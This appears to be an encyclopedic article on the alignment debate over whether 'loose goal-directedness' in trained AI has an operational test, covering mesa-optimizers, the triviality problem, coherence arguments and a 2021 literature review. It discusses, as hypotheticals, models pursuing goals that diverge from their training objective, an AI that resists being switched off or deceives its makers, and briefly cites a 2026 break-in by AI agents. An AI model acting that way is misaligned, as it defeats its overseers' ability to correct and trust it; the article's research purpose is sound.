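# The charge that loose goal-directedness lacked a crisp operational test

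## Loose goal-directedness and why a test was wanted

A system has loose goal-directedness if its behavior is well described as pursuing a goal, whatever happens inside it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their makers intend, and it took shape in 2019 and 2020 on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Researchers there had been asking whether a trained neural network might contain a search process with an objective of its own. Some of them proposed the looser question of whether the network acts as if it had a goal. Critics complained that nobody could say what would count as evidence against such a description, or how to measure its fit. Their complaint is spread across posts and comment threads, with no full statement in any single text. It amounts to a demand for an operational test, meaning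 a stated procedure that takes a system and returns a verdict or a number, and that can return "not goal-directed".

### Some terms, in a maze

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The maze is the *environment*. It has *states* (where the agent stands, where the doors are) and gives a *reward* of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. Part of a policy might be "at a fork, take the branch towards the nearest door". A *utility function* gives each outcome or history a number for how desirable it is, such as 1 for any run that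 ends at a door and 0 for any other run. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behavior to infer the reward it seems to pursue. For example, an observer who watches the agent walk to door after door infers that it is trying to reach doors.

In this example every door in training is red, so the observer could just as well infer that the agent is after red things. A reward for reaching doors and a reward for reaching red things agree on every training run, and differ only when the agent is put in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. An agent that then navigates skilfully to the red objects has kept its abilities but is pursuing a goal its makers never wanted.

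### A definition that looks inside

Hubinger and colleagues traced the danger to optimizers, which they defined as systems that search internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies, policies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A *mesa-optimizer* is an optimizer that another optimizer has produced. In machine learning, it is normally a neural network that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, has turned into an optimizer. The base objective is the criterion used to train the network, and the mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the two match.

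On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its outward behavior. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search; the optimizer is the person who designed it. Hubinger and colleagues used the term *behavioral objective* for the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from a system's behavior. They saw little use in it for systems that do not search, since even a bottle cap has the behavioral objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

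Evan Hubinger later explained the choice on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and for that he needed to know what one looks like inside, though he did not think a behavioral definition was wrong. Gradient descent has inductive biases, which are tendencies to settle on some internal arrangements (simple ones, for instance) over others that perform equally well in training. Hubinger argued that these biases favor search procedures, because search is fairly simple and generalizes well. It is much harder to ask whether they favor "something well described as an optimizer", since that phrase doesn't specify an internal arrangement.

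Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior, and that people know little about the insides of networks anyway. Hubinger agreed with both points but thought that behavior in training leaves open the important question of what the network has learned. A network that has learned to reach the end of a maze and one that has learned to reach a green arrow act identically as long as the arrow is at the end. Whether behavior alone can ever settle such a question became a separate dispute.

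### Barnett's objection

In a December 2019 forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer leaves out the cases that matter, including people. Hubinger and colleagues had used the human brain as their main illustration. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced brains that pursue other things, so some people decide not to have children. But Barnett wrote that most of what people do involves no explicit search. In the comments, he added that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, after heuristics have eliminated most of the options, and that he saw little reason to think the final comparison uses an explicit objective function. If humans are not mesa-optimizers, and humans can be dangerous, then a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer.

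Commenters resisted the argument from humans. One asked whether the September 11 attackers had not searched through plans in exactly the sense of the definition. Barnett conceded that deliberate planning might count and said he had in mind ordinary action, such as walking around or working at a job. Another commenter imagined a prisoner called Bob, who lives like any other inmate for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for one. To a prison architect, Bob is almost as serious a problem as an inmate who thinks only of escape. This seems a good answer, because it shows that an agent may be dangerous even if it spends little of its time on explicit search. Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later asked Hubinger how strictly he meant the term (the exchange appears on the forum page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). Hubinger said that he did mean mechanical search, and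 that humans probably count but are "fairly non-central".

Barnett's other case is harder to answer. He had earlier proposed a toy environment called Chests and Keys, a maze in which the agent earns reward by opening chests and needs keys to open them, so going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning the reward. Barnett imagined a simple feedforward network, one that passes its input through a fixed series of layers to an output. It has learned only to move along the wall when there is no key on the board, and otherwise to move towards the key in sight. It makes no plans and stores no objective. In a maze with far more keys than chests, it could go on competently gathering keys it has no use for. This thought experiment involves nothing unusual. The network fails in the same way as the agent that heads for red objects, but a definition based on internal search excludes it.

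Barnett proposed dropping the talk of optimization and speaking instead of "malign generalization", a term he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. It covers any system that is trained on one objective and, once in use, causes an outcome so bad that its makers would have preferred it to fail completely.

### Three levels

Mikulik sympathized but thought Barnett had retreated too far. In the exchange that followed, Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, separated three levels of worry:

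- **Most general:** the trained system generalizes badly, in some arbitrary way.
- **Middle:** it generalizes badly in such a way that it makes sense to call it goal-directed, and the goal differs from the base objective.
- **Most specific:** it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

A controller that drives its machine into a wall when given an unfamiliar input, for no apparent purpose, belongs only at the most general level. The nearest-key network seems to reach the middle level. A network that plans its route to the keys by comparing possible paths against a stored objective comes close to the most specific level.

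Shah worried about the middle level and thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about explicit search instead. This matters because people design remedies to fit the definition. If every dangerous network holds an explicit objective, one sensible plan is to use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to find and check that objective. The plan doesn't work for a dangerous network that has no explicit objective. Ideally, Shah would have liked people to test their proposals against the most general level as well, but expected most to fail there and did not think that failure ruled a proposal out.

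Mikulik also preferred the middle level, and admitted that he usually had it in mind when he used the word "mesa-optimiser", though this was improper usage. He split the 2019 paper's message into two claims. The first, which he was happy to give up, is that optimization is the right description of trained agents. The second is that, whatever the right description is, the agents' own goals will in general differ from the reward that shaped them. He wanted to keep this second claim, and "malign generalization" cannot express it because the term doesn't refer to goals. He also expected solutions to come from some definite view of how agents work. He thought that optimization was too much theory for the moment and that goal-directedness was not, even though researchers were "still figuring out how to characterise goals precisely", which is the problem behind the later complaint about testing.

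Not everyone adopted the middle position. Shah (2020), in the January survey *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, noted that the original definition has the advantage of specifying a mechanism for researchers to look for, but added that this becomes actively counterproductive if the risk comes from some other mechanism. It is also unclear exactly what counts as the specified mechanism, search. Mikulik was unsure about deep Q-networks, which do a rudimentary search by estimating the future reward of each available action and taking the highest. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, asked in the same collection of threads whether a fairly complex algorithm such as the fast Fourier transform would count. The narrow definition did eventually get an example when the research organization FAR AI released a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and presented it as a clear-cut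 mesa-optimizer for others to study.

### The intentional stance

The middle level depends on the words "makes sense to call it goal-directed", and the participants turned to the philosopher Daniel Dennett for their meaning. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing, such as a chess computer, will do. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics to its parts and traces the currents through its circuits. From the *design stance*, one assumes that it works as its makers intended, so that pressing a certain button will start a new game. From the *intentional stance*, one ascribes beliefs and desires to it and assumes that it acts rationally on them. One might then predict that the computer will move its queen because it wants to win and sees that the queen is threatened.

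Barnett used the idea to distinguish two reasons for modeling something as an optimizer. We may know that it searches internally, or we may not know how it works but find that our best model treats it as pursuing a goal. The second is the intentional stance. He suggested redefining mesa-optimizers in this second way, so that a network has whatever goal we ascribe to it when we take that stance. A mismatch between that goal and the base objective is then easy to state, whether or not the network searches internally. Tom Everitt, who studies the incentives of AI systems, had already pointed Mikulik to Dennett for much the same problem.

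Some people found the intentional stance unsatisfying. Mikulik pointed out that neuroscientists can study how goals work in the brain, and that people experience their own motives directly, so there is more to a goal than an observer's interpretation. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, considered expected utility maximization, the intentional stance and mesa-optimization, and thought none of them adequately characterized the goal-directed behavior he wanted to understand.

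Barnett's own example also raises a problem for his redefinition. Someone who watches the nearest-key network from outside will say that it prefers more keys to fewer, and Barnett called that a good model. He then said that anyone who knows the rule about walls and visible keys has a better model, one without an optimizer. If a system has a goal only when it is *best* modeled as having one, the network has a goal for the first observer but not the second. If being *well* modeled that way is enough, the network has a goal for both observers, but the definition must specify how good the model has to be.

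### What a test would have to supply

An operational test would first need a procedure, with stated steps that start from a system and its environment and end in a verdict or a number. Barnett had sketched something like this while discussing Chests and Keys. His idea was to program one agent to collect keys as well as possible and another to open chests as well as possible, then see which of them the trained agent resembles.

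The test would also need to be able to find that a network has no goal, because a method that finds a goal in everything, even bottle caps, can't show whether a particular network has one. Barnett's comparison is weak here because both of his reference agents have goals. It can show that keys fit better than chests, but it has no reference agent for a network that pursues neither.

Two people who apply the test independently to the same system should also get the same answer. Mikulik doubted that collecting keys would be enough to show mesa-optimization if the agent's policy were very simple, and saw "room for philosophical disagreement" there. The looser concept leaves at least as much room, as the two observers of the nearest-key network show. To prevent such disagreement, a test would have to specify in advance what its users may look at and how good a fit they require.

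Finally, the verdict has to predict behavior in new situations, which is why people wanted to talk about goals. In an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One searches ahead through the possible continuations, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table loses to almost anyone. Calling the first program goal-directed predicts that it will adapt in this way. Mikulik had a related worry that an outside description such as "it looks as if it optimizes for X" does not explain why the description works, so we can't use it to predict when it will stop working. One could test the nearest-key network by placing a key in plain view behind a barrier, with an open path that first leads away from the key. If "it seeks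 keys" is a good description, the network should take the path, whereas the rule that Barnett wrote down would send it straight at the barrier.

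## Why critics said the idea could not be tested

Most readers of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* will agree at once about which of Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs is trying to win. But agreeing on an easy pair doesn't give them a procedure for identifying goal-directed behavior, and Shah did not claim to have one. In his next post, in December 2018, he wrote that not all behavior is goal-directed, and added in a parenthesis that this was mainly because he had let "fuzzy intuitions" define the category instead of something more formal.

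Critics of the looser idea argued that if an observer may pick any goal, one always fits, so calling a system goal-directed rules nothing out. If the observer may pick only certain goals, somebody has to decide which, and nobody has a rule for that. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it has a goal. Much of the material for this argument comes from people who liked the looser idea, especially Shah.

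### A goal for every behavior

Shah's main subject was an argument based on theorems in decision theory. The best known of these, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways, which researchers call a *coherent* agent, chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples is not coherent. A trader could give it a cherry for its apple, a banana for the cherry and the apple back for the banana, charging a penny for each swap. Some people took the theorems to mean that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be a utility maximizer, and must therefore pursue some goal in ways that harm everyone else. Shah accepted the theorems but rejected the last step, because every possible behavior maximizes some utility function.

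An agent that makes four moves, each to the left or to the right, has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible histories. Suppose it goes left, right, right, left (LRRL). Under a utility function that gives 1 to LRRL and 0 to the other fifteen histories, the agent has earned the highest possible score, so it is a perfect maximizer of that function. If it had gone RRRR, the function that gives 1 to RRRR and 0 to the rest would have fitted just as well. Every history has such a function, so any behavior maximizes some utility function, and finding one that fits does not show that the agent is goal-directed. This is called the *triviality problem*.

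The functions are also easy to find. If each of the sixteen histories is scored either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to score them, and LRRL has the highest score or ties for it under 32,769 of these. Two of those 32,769 give every history the same score, so each fits all sixteen behaviors.

Shah's own version scores single moves. The agent earns 1 for each move its policy prescribes given the history so far, and 0 for any other move. Over four moves, following the policy earns 4 and any departure earns less. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper containing the same construction pointed out that this fails if the policy's second move ends the game. An agent that follows the policy then earns only 2, while one that disobeys only on the second move keeps the game going and earns 3. The fix is to give no reward after the first departure. Shah did not need this fix because he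 had assumed a game that never ends.

His examples included a robot that only twitches and an agent that acts at random. Each maximizes some utility function, but hardly anyone would say that either has a goal. The robot isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. A capable robot with that aim might secure its power supply to keep twitching, but a robot whose motors run on random numbers won't. If the motors break down, the robot's behavior still maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to their breaking down at exactly that moment.

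Philosophers of decision had already met this difficulty, which they called *fine individuation*. Someone who picks X over Y, then Y over Z, then Z over X seems to have circular preferences. But Y was offered at a different time and against a different alternative in each of the first two choices. A defender can always treat the two Ys as different things, and then no choice the person makes can show that the preferences are circular. One proposed solution is to ask people whether they were drawing such fine distinctions, but this is little help with a twitching robot, which can't answer.

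### Allowing only some goals

Forbidding goals about exact histories and allowing only those of the form "end in place X" does not solve the problem when an observer has seen only one run. Every run ends somewhere, and the observer can name that place as the goal. For example, if the same agent starts on square 10 of a row of numbered squares and each move takes it one square to the left or right, LRRL brings it back to square 10, and the observer can say that its goal was to end there.

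In a second run, the agent starts on square 12, plays LRRL again and finishes on square 12. "End on square 10" no longer fits, because the agent could have reached square 10 with three lefts and a right. "End on square 12" fits the second run but not the first. No other square fits either run, so the agent fails the test.

How many behaviors fail depends on the number of routes to each square:

| Final square | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
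|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histories from square 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Histories from square 12 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to play the two runs. A pair of runs passes if both finish on the same square, and the table gives (4 × 1) + (6 × 4) + (4 × 6) + (1 × 4) = 56 such pairs. The other 200 fail. If exact histories could count as goals, all 256 would pass. The goal also has to be a square the agent can reach from both starts. With an unreachable goal such as square 100, every history scores 0, so all histories are equally good and the triviality problem returns.

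This is an operational test, though a very small one. But an agent that plays LRRL from every square always finishes where it started, and returning to the starting point is a reasonable goal for a sentry. The agent fails the test only because someone decided beforehand that goals of that kind would not count.

### Who decides which goals count

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) argues that something similar happens whenever people apply coherence to real behavior. Ngo was examining a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that sufficiently optimized agents will look coherent to us because optimization will have removed any lapse a human could predict. The theorems concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, mostly over hypothetical choices, but an observer sees only actual behavior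 over a stretch of time. To apply the definition to that behavior, one has to decide what the agent's preferences are about. Ngo tried two answers, *states* (snapshots of the world at an instant) and *trajectories* (whole courses of events from beginning to end).

His test case is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If its preferences are about states, its choices are incoherent, because it has spent $150 to end up where it started. But the agent may value the round trip itself if its preferences are about trajectories. No set of observed choices can be incoherent under that interpretation, for the reason Shah gave.

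Defining goals in terms of states therefore looks like the better option, but it excludes aims that people really have. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't show whether she has succeeded, since records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play all of a great song, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

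A worse problem is that the traveler who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, it is in a new state, so the three moves it paid for never formed a circle, and preferences about states don't rule out any behavior either. Someone who refuses an ice cream and then accepts the same offer a second later strikes us as inconsistent because we ignore the memory of having refused, but the theorems don't require us to ignore it. In a revised version of the post, Ngo added that an observer doesn't know an agent's beliefs either, and that for any finite record of actions, some strange set of starting beliefs will justify it.

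Ngo later lost confidence in his two definitions, though he stood by his broad argument. Coherence constrains behavior only after humans have sorted outcomes by the features they find important, so the constraint comes from their judgment rather than from the mathematics. He recommended that people talk about goal-directedness in Shah's sense instead, partly because it is "more upfront about being inherently subjective". That reason concedes the critics' point that the concept lacks an objective test.

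One commenter tried to save the formal approach by grouping trajectories when no optimizing process in the world is likely to favor one over another. Nobody cares which random pattern a robot twitches in, for example, so a utility function would not be allowed to single out the pattern that occurred. The test on the row of squares likewise counts only the final square and ignores the route. Ngo answered that coherence theorems add little to an argument that relies on facts about which goals to expect. The grouping is still useful for testing because it makes it possible for a system to fail the test, but testers who group trajectories differently may reach different verdicts about the same system.

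Grace argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that a system isn't coherent just because someone can rationalize its behavior as coherent. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what would make a system coherent. Ngo replied that Shah had shown that the purely behavioral notion of utility maximization applies to any agent. In Ngo's view, people lacked an account of what coherence means for a real agent, and a stronger argument for why AI will be coherent would not fill that gap. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary by Grace's research group, AI Impacts, accepts Shah's point that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence.

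The argument was still going on in 2026. One participant, citing that July's break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, objected that Shah's construction misses the point. The participant argued that reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles, so it will not produce machines that care about exact histories. Another participant agreed that this argument was valid but said that it adds a premise, that the agent cares about outcomes, and that Shah's point was only that the premise is necessary. The training argument gives a tester good reason to try goals about outcomes first, but it doesn't settle how finely to divide the outcomes.

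### Disagreements that more evidence would not settle

Hubinger and colleagues defined a system's behavioral objective, or outward goals, in terms of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, and introduced the definition with the words "more formally". A reader objected on the forum that the definition was extremely far from formal, because it is unclear what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would be.

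The reader asked whether the method assumes that the agent is optimal or allows it to have biases. If an agent in a maze turns away from a door, an observer who assumes optimality will conclude that it doesn't want the door, while one who allows for biases may conclude that it wants the door but is bad at finding it. The reader also asked how to determine the available actions, which in the maze could be single steps or whole trips to a door. The last question was how to break ties between rewards that are equally good on the training data, as "reach doors" and "reach red things" are when every door is red.

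One author conceded the whole objection and said he didn't think they had meant to write "more formally" there. This matters for the charge because the passage was the nearest thing to a stated method, and its undefined parts determine the verdict. People who filled in those parts differently would have different tests.

Barnett started a different dispute in January 2020, when he followed up his complaint about mesa-optimizers with an example that does no search. It uses Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a program learns to fire a craft's thrusters so as to come down on a landing pad. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags. In Barnett's version every pad in training is also red, and the program learns to go by the color. He wrote out what it might have learned as three rules:

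- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right at 45%.
- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

Over terrain with a blue pad and a red crater, this craft will guide itself competently to the crater.

Barnett saw the agent as a set of rules, and thought that describing it as maximizing a utility function would generally cause more confusion than clarity. To show that such agents could be highly capable, he imagined one with the same outer layer of if-then rules, but whose rules call powerful subroutines, for instance to prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger answered that this agent was just an optimizer with a piecewise objective, meaning one that depends on which case applies. He found such objectives natural and thought interpretability tools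 could make sense of them fairly easily.

Barnett replied with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Barnett asked why one would describe this person as maximizing the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in worlds where it lands tails, instead of just describing the two cases. One might as well say that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the outputs that its source code leads to. The exchange stalled with a complaint of misunderstanding and an offer to continue by video call.

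The dispute over whether a list of cases is an objective is about the best evidence the debate produced for the charge. Both men had the agent's rules in front of them and, as far as one can tell, agreed about what it would do, so neither watching it longer nor looking inside it would have helped. They also had a factual disagreement. Hubinger accepted that simple agents like the lander can go wrong without optimizing, but suspected that only optimizers are capable enough to pose a serious risk. Future systems may show whether he was right about that, but they will not settle the first dispute.

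The lander's behavior can also be explained by either a mistaken belief or a different goal. Barnett first called the craft "mistaken" about where the pad was, then pointed out that one could equally well describe it as perfectly correct about where the red ground was and as having a goal that runs counter to ours. Both descriptions fit every flight. A commenter took the ease of switching between them as a sign that talk of different goals was anthropomorphic here. A partial test is whether the agent corrects its behavior as it learns more about the world, as it should if it has merely made an error, but Barnett did not expect the lander to do so.

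### Asking for the best explanation

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in December 2019 with *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted Shah's construction, in which some goal will always fit a system's behavior, but thought it missed an important connection. In his view, the important question is whether a goal is the *best* way to predict the system.

Assuming a goal may be the best way to predict a system because it saves effort. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but would usually do better to ask what they would play in its position if they wanted to win. Or assuming a goal may be best because it shortens the description. Fernandez imagined sending someone a program to predict the twitching robot. The program could print "twitch" over and over. Or it could model the whole world, consider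 the consequences of different movements, and pick those that maximize a utility function which gives 1 to the consequences of whatever the robot actually does. Fernandez compared this utility function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The second program would be longer than the first and would predict nothing more.

This deals with the triviality problem. The function that gives 1 to LRRL already contains the sequence LRRL, so a program that uses it has to store the four moves and then search sixteen histories to find them again. A program that just prints the four moves is shorter. A behavior can therefore fail the test even when a utility function fits it, as the twitching robot's does.

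The proposal also answers an argument about complexity from the co-author who had found the gap in Shah's construction. He thought machines with truly arbitrary policies were probably impossible to build, because they would amount to lookup tables larger than the universe. He concluded that real intelligence would tend towards goals. Shah pointed to the twitching robot, which is simple and has no goal. The robot fits Fernandez's account because it has a short description, but not one that mentions a goal.

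Shah raised a different objection: if the definition is used to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument applies to laptops. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had intentions, and for people without technical expertise that may be the best model available. By that argument, they should worry that their laptops will take over the world. Someone in the thread replied by comparing laptops with mice, which behave like agents but aren't dangerous, and argued that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimizer. This answers the worry about danger, but under the definition the relatives and a technician would still reach different conclusions about whether the same laptop is goal-directed.

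Fernandez knew that his first sense of "best" depends on the observer's abilities and goals. The second depends on the programming language, but he noted that switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most an additive constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This limit settles which of two programs is shorter only when the difference between them is large relative to the constant. Suppose that in one language the shortest goal-based program is 300 bits shorter than the shortest mechanical one, and that the constant is 1,000 bits. Either length could shift by up to 1,000 bits in the other language, so the mechanical program might well be shorter there.

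Another commenter liked the definition but doubted that it would help answer the most important questions, such as whether a proposed AI would deceive its makers. Testing whether a utility maximizer is the best model of a system requires working out how the system behaves and comparing that with how a range of maximizers would behave. Anyone who can do that can probably tell directly whether the system will deceive them. Fernandez had said what to compare but not how to compare it, and later researchers worked on that problem using formal measures.

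### Asking for predictions

Shah's own suggestion, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, was that an agent is goal-directed if one can predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some particular goal. People reason this way when they worry that an AI will resist being switched off. They have not seen the AI in that situation, but they assume it has a goal and notice that it can't achieve that goal when it is off.

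On the row of squares, this requirement separates the two kinds of goal. A utility function that gives 1 to playing LRRL from square 10, and 0 to everything else, predicts nothing about a run from square 12, because every history from there scores 0. "End on square 10" predicts three lefts and a right, in some order. After each new run, an observer can extend the first function by giving a 1 to whatever happened, but that is too late to predict it. If the tester has to write the goal down before the new run, the behavior can prove it wrong.

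Someone later pointed out that Shah's argument about histories works less well once we specify how a system would behave in situations that don't arise, which we can often do in practice. Shah conceded that utility maximization is not vacuous in that case, but he didn't think this changed his main conclusion.

"Do whatever this policy prescribes" is also a goal of a sort, and it predicts behavior perfectly in every circumstance. Shah did not want to count it, or "pick actions that start with the letter A", but he did want to count something like human well-being. He admitted that he did not know how to distinguish such cases in theory. Fernandez's criterion helps somewhat. One can apply the letter A rule without modeling what the actions will lead to, so a description in terms of goals and consequences is longer and predicts no better. The two replies work better together, but they still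 leave open how many correct predictions are enough and how unfamiliar the new circumstances must be. Another difficulty is that an agent may want to reach square 10 but be bad at getting there.

Shah also argued that a goal may be our best model of a system only because we know little about the system. People once explained rain and wind by gods, and the complexity of living things by a designer, because they had no better model. Similarly, we might predict that OpenAI Five, a program that plays a team video game, will do whatever wins. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can predict that it has never seen certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. But if the goal predicts behavior in new situations with high precision and accuracy, we have learned something about the system itself. A tester needs a standard of accuracy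 to tell these cases apart, and Shah did not propose one.

### Whether search is any clearer

Defenders of the looser idea could also answer that the narrow definition is no easier to apply. In the discussion under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a commenter asked whether an objective function encoded in the connections of a neural network counts as explicit. Barnett thought not, because calling something explicit means that its content could be extracted easily. On that reading, the narrow definition has the same dependence on the observer that critics disliked in the looser idea. A network could become a mesa-optimizer without changing, because somebody had built better interpretability tools.

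Search is no clearer as a test of goal-directedness. When a commenter asked whether computing the fastest route to Paris involved a search, Barnett said that it did, but that the fault was in the rules that called on the search. Shah's agent searches its available actions for one beginning with A, yet he didn't consider it goal-directed. Hubinger himself said on AXRP that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define".

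Everitt questioned whether knowing an agent's internal objective leads to better predictions. He described an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. In unfamiliar surroundings the model may stop making sense, and then knowing the objective won't be enough to predict what the agent will do. Mikulik replied that looking inside the agent at least lets us predict the kind of failure, in which the objective doesn't connect properly to the rest of the system. This is an advantage of the narrow definition, but it depends on knowing the mechanism and doesn't help anyone decide which mechanisms count as search. The looser idea was therefore not uniquely vague, since neither idea came with a procedure for testing it.

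In a later thread about the meaning of "inner alignment", one participant doubted that AI systems that optimize are clearly different from those that don't, since any AI that does a task well is in some sense optimizing for it. Another replied that a precise mathematical definition was too high a standard, and that it is enough to point to archetypal optimizing algorithms and say "stuff like that". When the first participant persisted, the second contrasted memorizing which actions did well in similar training situations with predicting the consequences of each action in order to rank them.

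Many useful concepts work like this, and archetypes are good enough for Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs. They help much less with Barnett's larger agent, whose outer layer resembles a list of memorized responses and whose subroutines resemble an optimizer. Two people with the same archetypes in mind can still weigh those resemblances differently unless they first agree on which ones matter. A January 2021 literature review tried to write down such an agreement as five tests.

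## The five tests in the 2021 literature review

Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published a literature review on goal-directedness on the Alignment Forum in January 2021. It belonged to a series that Shimi had opened two months earlier with *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (2020). Shah had outlined some alternatives to building AI that pursues goals. Shimi, Campolo and Collman thought it was hard to choose among them, because nobody can say which designs are less goal-directed than others while the term rests on fuzzy intuitions.

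The 2021 literature review picked out five intuitions that recurred in the work of alignment researchers, philosophers and psychologists, and turned each into a test that could "falsify" a proposed definition. It did not propose a definition of its own. It justified this use of intuitions with a suggestion from the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy that they play the part in philosophy that experimental data play in science. A definition should agree with the intuitions in simple and obvious cases. It may contradict one of them if most of the others firmly support it.

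Shimi and his co-authors did not necessarily share these intuitions. When Shah drafted a newsletter summary listing five properties that "should be true" of a goal-directed system, Shimi objected that the review had only extracted the properties from the literature, and Shah changed the wording. Shimi and his co-authors also doubted that a yes-or-no property would be of much use. They assumed only that goal-directedness has levels, some of which may not be comparable with others.

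### Which goals count

The first test deals with the triviality problem. A definition fails if it lets any utility function count as a goal. To pass, it has to use a narrower set of utility functions or treat goals as something other than utility functions. The review looked for defenses of utility functions against Shah's criticism and found none. Those who argued with his post disputed what follows from the coherence theorems.

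There was less agreement about how to narrow the set. Shah expected an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits into a program has to be fairly simple. A forum writer called Hoagy proposed counting only functions under which the agent's actions systematically affect its expected utility. The idea is that an agent with a goal works to bring something about, rather than getting the top score whatever it does. On the row of squares, this would exclude the two functions that give all sixteen histories the same score. It doesn't obviously exclude the function that gives 1 to LRRL and 0 to everything else, because under that function a first move to the right guarantees a score of 0.

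Ngo preferred to abandon utility functions over states of the world. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he suggested that an agent's goals are made of whatever concepts the agent has, and that these may concern its own thoughts, moral rules or outcomes in the world. A tester would then have to find the concepts inside the network. According to the review, researchers were far from being able to do this, or even from agreeing on what a concept is. One encouraging result came from Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose program infers goals expressed as logical relations between objects (for instance, that the red block is on the blue one). It did better than a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, and its guesses resembled those of people who had watched the same behavior.

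Of the five tests, this one comes closest to a plain yes or no, but it is very easy to pass. Forbidding only the two constant functions leaves 65,534 of the 65,536 ways to score the four-move histories. That counts as a restricted set, yet each of the sixteen histories still has a function that fits only that history.

### Beating the mechanical account

The second test requires a definition to supply a way to explain systems by their goals. It also requires that the more goal-directed a system is, the more these explanations outdo mechanical ones at prediction. The comparison counts both how precise the predictions are and how little work they take.

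Their example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Someone who assumes that it wants to win can't predict its next move, but can predict that it will win and that it won't play a terrible move. Shah had made the same point about a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, in which he could predict that Carlsen would win but not which moves Carlsen would make.

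The test comes largely from Dennett, who thought that moving from the physical stance to the design stance, or from there to the intentional stance, is justified only if it improves one's predictions. He held that a thing truly has beliefs exactly when the intentional stance works for it, and he was willing to include thermostats. The physicist Max Tegmark gave a similar definition in his book *Life 3.0*, where goal-oriented behavior is "behavior more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". A soccer player's winning shot is easiest to explain by her aim of scoring, while Newton's laws are enough to explain the ball's motion.

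One difficulty for this test is Shah's earlier point that a goal may be our best model of a system only because we know little about it. If so, the advantage of the goal-based explanation will shrink as researchers learn more about the system, even if the system stays the same.

He also commented on a draft of the review that this was a reasonable account of what people mean by goals, but that he couldn't learn much about AI risk from it, which was why he wanted a definition. The authors answered that human intuitions are most reliable about systems that people can explain by goals, so a scenario involving such a system deserves more credence. This answer is weak because it concerns how far to trust the person describing the scenario, and leaves open whether systems that are easy to explain are more dangerous.

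### Goals and habits

According to the third test, more goal-directed systems should generalize better, given a suitable definition of generalization that captures how behavior adapts to a changed environment. The review found nobody who denied this connection, at least for systems with some competence. The claim is that a goal-directed system will often adapt, though it may not cope with every change.

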